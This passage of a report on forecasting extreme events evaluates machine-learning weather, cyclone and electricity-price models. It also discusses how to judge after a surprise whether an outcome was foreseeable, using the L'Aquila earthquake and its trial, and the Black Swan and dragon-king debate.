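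That growing advantage came mainly from avoiding false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the heat record came from cases where no record occurred. At k = 2, ECMWF's ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, and only 28 combinations of grid cell and time exceeded the threshold. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the physical ensemble has a slightly different climate from ERA5, which was used to define the records and train most of the networks. Wessel and colleagues had found that the same ensemble forecast heat records too rarely when compared with the operational analysis.

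The evidence for cold is more direct. At k = 2, two days ahead, WeatherNext 2's average score on the cold events that occurred was 0.38 degrees, against 0.74 for ECMWF. The results for wind were mixed. A small version of the GenCast model was 29% worse than ECMWF at the record two days ahead, and WeatherNext 2 was about 5% worse at k = 2 ten days ahead.

### Tropical cyclones with probabilistic models

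The withholding test showed that a network can track a cyclone well while badly underestimating its strength. Probabilistic models still have a milder form of this weakness. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, studied 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each lead time, they smoothed the ensemble members' storm positions into a probability map and computed its logarithmic score at the storm's true position.

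FGN scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, and better than an operational version of GenCast on 78%. FGN's average score was 12.13 and ECMWF's was 13.06 (lower is better), so FGN gave the true position a density about 2.5 times as high on average (geometric mean). FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately.

FGN's peak winds were nevertheless too weak at short and intermediate lead times, as were GenCast's, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The ensembles were also miscalibrated. Large-scale winds, which are seldom extreme, mostly determine a cyclone's track, so the 90% is little evidence that FGN can extrapolate to an unprecedented storm. Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms that had occurred and scored only the ensemble members that contained them, so they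 did not test whether the models forecast cyclones that never formed.

### Foundation models and language models on price spikes

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained in advance on data from many fields and then applied to a new series without further training. Their training data may already include the test period. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* therefore tested four of them on a familiar 2014 competition and on new hourly electricity prices from 2025. None would have finished in the top five of the 2014 competition. The table gives selected results for day-ahead forecasts of the 2025 prices.

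| Method | Average absolute error | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price from an earlier period (seasonal baseline) | 5.79 | not given |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical model | 4.64 | 1.96 |
| Chronos 2, past prices only | 4.70 | 1.87 |
| Chronos 2, with inputs such as load, solar output and fuel prices | 4.11 | 1.63 |
| CING-LEAR, designed for electricity prices | 4.20 | 1.66 |
| Average of the last two | 3.92 | 1.54 |

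Without the added inputs, Chronos 2 was no better than ARIMA on absolute error. The inputs reduced Chronos 2's error by about 13%. The average of Chronos 2 and CING-LEAR was also the best method during spikes. But the test selected spikes by outcome and counted one price in ten as a spike, so most spikes were probably well within the training range.

Australian prices are a harder test because they ranged from −1,000 to 17,500 dollars between 2023 and mid-2025. In *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility*, Gani, He and colleagues (2026) trained recent network designs and three standard ones on data from 2023 and 2024, then tested them on the first half of 2025. The recent designs often failed to beat the standard ones, and all of them did much worse on extreme and negative prices. The networks' only inputs were past prices and, for the recent designs, the calendar, so their failures may reflect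 missing information, such as wind forecasts, as much as an inability to extrapolate.

A language model could supply some of the missing information by reading the grid operator's notices about outages and reserve shortfalls. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* tested this for predicting the start of price spikes in Australia. The language model only extracted features from the notices, and a separate model based on decision trees calculated the probabilities. The baselines were a numeric model that included the operator's own price forecasts, the decision-tree model refitted without text, and a model that used simple rules to extract features from the notices.

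In the development period, from 2022 to 2024, notices improved forecasts a day ahead but not an hour ahead. For the day-ahead forecasts, the simple rules worked almost as well as the language model. The final test used August to October 2026, after the language model's release, so it could not have memorised the prices. Its Brier score was 0.09% worse than the numeric model's an hour ahead. A day ahead, it was 0.37% better than the refitted model without text, with a 95% interval from 9.74% worse to 1.39% better. Only five spikes began in those two months, on three days, so the test could neither confirm nor rule out a benefit.

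### Generating storms that have not happened

The shortage of extreme events limits all of these tests, and one response is to generate more of them. A differentiable weather model makes this possible, because software can calculate how each small change to the starting state would alter the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with learned corrections, to turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce

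The objective function is the squared difference between the forecast pressure measure at the target and its desired value, plus a penalty for the size of the changes and a penalty for abrupt motion in the first hour.

After 1,000 rounds, Fiona turned west towards the coast and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. The most important changes were to a trough of low pressure outside the tropics, which merged with the hurricane. When the penalty on the size of the changes was five times as strong, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, so the storm's intensity depends partly on a setting the user chooses.

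Hakim and Agrawal stress that the method does not give the storm's probability. They made 1,000 forecasts with similarly sized random changes to the starting state, and none came close to the generated storm. The trough was about as cold as any on record there at that time of year. The model's grid is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The result can help assess whether a city's defences could withstand such a storm, but a forecaster cannot use it directly to set the tail of a predictive distribution.

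To estimate the probability of an extreme, the search has to track how strongly it favours extremes. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a simplified climate model in parallel. At set times, a fast neural network forecast where each simulation was heading. The method then duplicated those heading towards a heatwave, stopped some of the others, and adjusted the weights to keep the final probabilities correct. For example, if it split one run into four, each copy carried a quarter of the original's weight.

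For week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest, 400 runs of a physical model guided by a neural network reproduced the frequencies found in 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for events expected once in tens of thousands of years. Without the guidance, 400 runs were reliable only for events expected up to about once in 50 years. A generalised Pareto tail fitted to 400 ordinary runs gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide for events expected about once in 10,000 years. The neural network on its own got the frequencies wrong even for events expected every few decades, although its short forecasts were good enough to guide the physical model.

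Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data of weather networks. The withholding test gives some reason to expect this to work, because FourCastNet forecast Category 5 cyclones well only when its training data included strong tropical cyclones. But the simulated extremes would have to be realistic, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely the extremes in their simplified climate model match real ones.

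## Judging after a surprise whether it was foreseeable

When an extreme outcome surprises a forecaster, someone has to decide whether the model needs changing. The surprise alone can't settle this, because an unforeseeable outlier and a predictable extreme that the forecaster missed look the same at first. A reviewer therefore recovers the forecast as issued, notes the probability it gave the outcome, calculates how many such surprises were expected, checks whether other forecasters with the same information gave a higher probability, and examines every earlier occasion with the same warning signs.

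### Recovering the forecast and its probability

The reviewer needs the archived forecast with its time stamp. Rerunning today's model on the old inputs is a poor substitute, because the developers may have changed the model since, perhaps in response to this event, and data providers often correct their measurements later. The time stamp also shows what information was available when the forecast was made. Hartmuth, Büeler and Wernli (2026), in *Predictability of extreme surface weather associated with Mediterranean cyclones*, studied storms that ECMWF's ensemble can forecast accurately only a few days ahead. A flood from such a storm could therefore be an unforeseeable outlier for a ten-day forecast and a predictable extreme for a two-day one.

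The reviewer uses the predictive distribution to calculate the probability of an outcome at least as extreme as the one that occurred. If the PIT value was 0.9995, the forecast gave a 0.05% probability to an outcome that high or higher. The probability of an equally large surprise in either direction was 0.1%, which is the better figure if a price crash would have led to a review as the spike did.

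When the forecaster issued only a single value or a reassuring sentence, the reviewer can still estimate what probability the information available at the time supported, but can't say how far the forecast fell short of that probability.

### How many surprises were due

An hourly forecast issued all year should miss its 99.9% interval about nine times, so one miss is not evidence of a fault. If the hours were independent, a calibrated forecast would have 15 or more misses in about 3% of years and 20 or more in fewer than one year in 1,000. In practice misses cluster, and three in one windless night should count as roughly one surprise. A company that forecasts 20 markets this way should expect about 175 misses a year, and its managers will probably hear only about the expensive ones.

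How much should a single event raise the reviewer's suspicions? Suppose the reviewer starts with a 5% belief that the model's tail probabilities are ten times too low, and an event with a forecast probability of 0.1% then happens. Its probability was 1% if the model is faulty and 0.1% if it is sound, so the belief in a fault becomes

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.34.

If another such event happened on the next occasion, the belief would rise to 84%. But the 34% figure assumes the forecaster stated 0.1% only once. The table shows how the figure changes if the forecaster stated it on many independent occasions and the event happened on exactly one of them.

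| Occasions with a forecast of 0.1% | Events expected if the model is sound | Events expected if it is ten times too low | Belief in a fault after one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.006% |

One event in 1,000 occasions is strong evidence that the model is sound. A reviewer who looked only at the day of the event would conclude nearly the opposite, so the calculation also has to include the occasions without an event.

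### Outcomes outside the ensemble

Even when an ensemble forecast is reliable, the outcome sometimes lies outside the range of its members, though people often call this a failure. If the outcome and 51 members are independent draws from the same distribution, the outcome has a 1 in 52 chance of being the highest value and the same chance of being the lowest. It therefore falls outside the members' range 2/52 of the time, or 3.8%. For a daily forecast in one town, that is about 14 days a year.

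Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz studied these outcomes in *Predicting outliers in ensemble forecasts* (2011) and *On the predictability of outliers in ensemble forecasts* (2012). They note that operational ensembles often miss more frequently than the formula allows, usually because the members are too close together. They also proved that a forecaster can use even a perfect ensemble to predict such outcomes better than the base rate does.

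A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose tomorrow's temperature always has a standard deviation of 2 degrees around its expected value, and each of the 51 members is a random draw from that distribution. The members typically span about 9 degrees, and if that range is centred correctly, the outcome has a 2.4% chance of falling outside it. On a day when the members span only 7 degrees by chance, the probability is 8%, again assuming the range is centred correctly. The average over all days, including those when the members are off-centre, is 3.8%.

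Siegert and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to an operational ensemble. The regression's probabilities had a better Brier score than the base rate, by about as much as the theory for perfect ensembles predicts. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely a miss was on that particular day, given the ensemble, and use 3.8% only if nothing more specific is available.

Including a member as extreme as the outcome is also only a weak success for an ensemble. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) compared a very large machine-learning ensemble with ECMWF's 51-member ensemble in the summer of 2023, the hottest on record. In 96% of cases, both had at least one member as hot as the outcome. A perfect 51-member ensemble would do so 98% of the time, so ECMWF's missed the outcome at most about twice as often as it should have. But in an ensemble of thousands, a single hot member represents a probability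 below 0.1%, which few users would treat as a warning.

### Other forecasters and earlier occasions

If a competitor with the same information gave the event a much higher probability, the surprise may have been a predictable extreme that the forecaster missed. The comparison is fair only if the competitor's forecast met the same deadline. For example, a reviewer looking at the early hours of 12 April 2015 would want to know what price the Austrian exchange had published that morning.

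With enough competing forecasters, one will usually have been right by luck. If 20 forecasters each warn independently and at random on 5% of days, there will be at least one warning on about 64% of days. The reviewer should therefore check each forecaster's record over all days, because judging only the days when disasters happened favours anyone who constantly predicts disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

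The last step is to estimate the conditional probability from history. Suppose a price crash followed a forecast of strong wind on a public holiday. If 40 earlier holidays had such a wind forecast and eight of them had a crash, the probability was about 20%, and a model that gave the crash a 0.1% chance missed a predictable extreme. If only one of 200 such holidays had a crash, the probability was about 0.5%. As with the 2021 heatwave, the reviewer should leave the event itself out of the count. The definition of the warning sign also has to stay fairly broad, because a reviewer who adds enough details after the event can describe a day that had no precedent, or one whose only precedent was followed by a crash.

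### The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009

The earthquake that struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, early on 6 April 2009 had a magnitude of 6.3 and killed 309 people. Small tremors had shaken the area since January, including one above magnitude 4 on 30 March. The location was no surprise, according to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a report the Italian government requested after the disaster. A 2004 national hazard map had marked the zone as one of the country's most dangerous. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have foreseen the timing.

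No numerical forecast exists to recover. On 31 March a panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met in L'Aquila and concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors a sure precursor of a strong earthquake. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, had told the press that there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. In *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan (2013), who chaired the international commission, calls the panel's conclusion scientifically correct but incomplete, and De Bernardinis's statement incorrect.

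Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, reconstructed the probabilities that the tremors supported. In any region, the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or more roughly follows

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

The parameter a reflects how active the region is, and b reflects how quickly earthquakes become rarer with size. When b is 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes them ten times rarer. Standard short-term models raise the probability of a large earthquake when there are more tremors, but keep b fixed. Around L'Aquila, b fell from 1.0 to 0.66 in the week before the main shock. Magnitudes 1.3 and 6.3 are five units apart, so the expected number of small tremors for each large earthquake fell from 10⁵ (100,000) to 10^3.3 (about 2,000). Each tremor therefore implied a chance of a large earthquake about 50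 times higher than before.

| Basis of the estimate | Probability of magnitude 6.3 or more that day |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | about 0.0002% |
| Standard models, just before the main shock | 0.005–0.01% |
| Model that also updates b, just before the main shock | up to 0.45% |

Gulia and colleagues give the long-run probability as 0.002%, but this looks like a mistake. Their recurrence time of 1,200 years implies 0.0002%, as does their statement that the final probability was more than 1,000 times the background probability.

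The probability stayed low because it started low. One chance in 440,000 a day, multiplied by 100 (Jordan's upper estimate of the increase), is still one in 4,400. Even the model with a changing b gave a 99.5% chance of no such earthquake that day. That figure is the least reliable, because Gulia and colleagues calculated it for a sequence they already knew had ended in disaster. They say the model needs testing on many past sequences, including those with no main shock.

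Gasperini, Lolli and Vannucci (2016), in *Relative frequencies of seismic main shocks after strong shocks in Italy*, used a catalogue for 1960 to 2014 that contains about 1,100 shocks with magnitudes from 4.0 to just under 4.5, like the one on 30 March. An earthquake of magnitude 6 or more followed within a week and 30 kilometres in 0.4% of cases, which is four or five shocks. At least one of these shocks preceded the L'Aquila earthquake itself, so the figure available beforehand was a little lower. It was still roughly 100 times the long-run chance of such an earthquake near L'Aquila in a given week. A week's alert after every shock of this size would have been a false alarm more than 99% of the time. It would also have missed some of the worst earthquakes, because only four of the seven in the catalogue had a shock of this size in the month before.

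Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti*, put the probability of a strong earthquake after such a shock at about 2%. Gasperini and colleagues found 4.1% for magnitude 5.5 or more. Much of the difference may come from different definitions of a strong earthquake.

Earthquake sequences that end without a major earthquake are easy to forget. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan and Jones, 2010) describes a swarm near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault in March 2009, two weeks before the L'Aquila disaster. The state's expert panel estimated a 1–5% chance of a major earthquake on the fault over the next several days, well above the Italian frequency of 0.4% a week, but none followed.

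The L'Aquila earthquake was therefore close to the unforeseeable end of the scale, but the rise in its probability was foreseeable, and officials didn't tell residents about it. Whether they should have evacuated anyone depends on which probability we use. van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. Gulia and colleagues found that it would have been worthwhile for people in the weakest buildings, assuming it cost 50 dollars per person per day and a life was worth 1 million dollars. Under those assumptions, evacuation is worthwhile when someone's daily chance of death exceeds 0.005%. If the probability of an earthquake is 0.01%, this means a person's chance of dying in it must exceed 50%, but if the probability is 0.45%, the chance only has to exceed about 1%.

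Grandori and Guagenti point out that cheaper measures were available, such as choosing assembly points and advising people to leave damaged houses. They argue that a false alarm would have added almost no disruption that week, because the tremors had already disrupted daily life. In 1920, many people in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany slept outdoors after a shock that everyone felt, which kept the death toll down when a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck the next day.

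### How the trial ended

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. The charges concerned 29 of the deaths, according to Eos, a news magazine for earth scientists. Scientific societies protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but prosecutors argued that the defendants had assessed the risk badly and falsely reassured the public. Jordan recounts the testimony of Vincenzo Vittorini, who persuaded his family to stay indoors after a strong tremor a few hours before the main shock, recalling official claims that each shock made a large one less likely. His wife and daughter died when the building collapsed.

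In October 2012 the court found all seven guilty and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court cleared the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, Italy's national institute for geophysics. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). So the only person whose conviction stood was the official whose reassurance had been wrong given the information available at the time.

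Grandori and Guagenti had proposed a similar standard in 2009. They argued that critics may fault a decision-maker's method or the completeness of the analysis, but that a single outcome cannot show that the decision was wrong. They applied the standard to false alarms too, such as the alert that Italian authorities issued in Garfagnana in 1985 after a magnitude 4.2 shock.

### Whether some events are unforeseeable in themselves

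A review after a surprise assumes that foreseeability depends on the information available, but some writers treat it as a property of the event. The best-known term for an unforeseeable event is Nassim Taleb's "Black Swan". MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*, an extract from Taleb's book, lists three attributes of such an event: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it seem predictable.

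The third attribute is a fair warning to reviewers. The main objection to the Black Swan label is that people apply it to any large shock without checking the first attribute. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, notes that wars, famines and pandemics have happened often enough to have usable base rates. The 2021 heatwave would have looked like a Black Swan in a fit to past yearly maxima, yet weather forecasts predicted it days ahead. Taleb's answer is that predicting an exceptional event matters less than being able to survive it. This is sound advice when probabilities are unknowable, but it gives forecasters no way to identify those cases.

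Didier Sornette, by contrast, argues that some extreme events can be predicted. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he uses "dragon-kings" for extremes that don't belong to the same statistical population as smaller events. Sornette's six examples include stock market losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes. In many systems, event sizes follow a power law, and on the Black Swan view a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop growing, so nothing distinguishes it beforehand. *Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings as a direct refutation of this idea. According to Sornette, they arise when a system approaches a tipping point, often through self-amplifying feedback, and this produces symptoms that an observer can detect in advance.

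The main objection is that a mechanism identified after the event may not have given a usable warning before it. For earthquakes, the international commission reviewed proposed precursors from radon gas to animal behaviour and found none that had led to a successful short-term prediction scheme. Standard models treat foreshocks and main shocks as physically the same and still reproduce many features of real earthquake sequences. Sornette replies in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that his group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese stocks. Warnings published in advance are much better evidence than explanations afterwards, but their value depends on how many other warnings were false alarms. The idea that a mechanism can give advance warning is plausible for some systems, such as the simulated turbulent flow whose bursts became almost certain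 shortly beforehand.

*On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in how known factors combine. Paté-Cornell objects that industry and government have used both terms as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. Claims Journal (2012) reports that Paté-Cornell instead recommends a systematic risk analysis based on history and fundamental knowledge. The analyst breaks the system into parts, estimates a probability for each, and combines them. For example, if three conditions each occur on 10% of days and are independent, they coincide on one day in 1,000. If the same weather system tends to bring all three, and each makes the next 50% likely, they coincide on one day in 40. An accident that looked like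 a perfect storm may therefore have been fairly likely.

Such an analysis can miss a possibility that nobody thought of. De Neufville gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the explosion. The other also reacted, and the yield was two and a half times what they expected. Paté-Cornell defends the method on the grounds that analysts use it precisely when they lack statistics about the whole system. A rough probability with its assumptions written down is also easier to correct than a metaphor, but it will still be wrong if the physics behind it is wrong.

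On the view that Lerch and colleagues formalise, whether an event was foreseeable depends on the information set, because its probability is conditional on that set. A reviewer who includes everything knowable in principle will find hardly any outliers, while one who includes only what the forecaster happened to read will find hardly any missed extremes. Reviewers can address this by fixing the information set before looking at the outcome, naming a deadline and the data and models that a competent forecaster could have used by then. Grandori and Guagenti show how much the choice can matter with a hypothetical second precursor that is as informative as a foreshock and linked to foreshocks only through the earthquakes themselves. Either sign alone would imply a 2% chance of a strong earthquake, but the two together would imply 62.5%.
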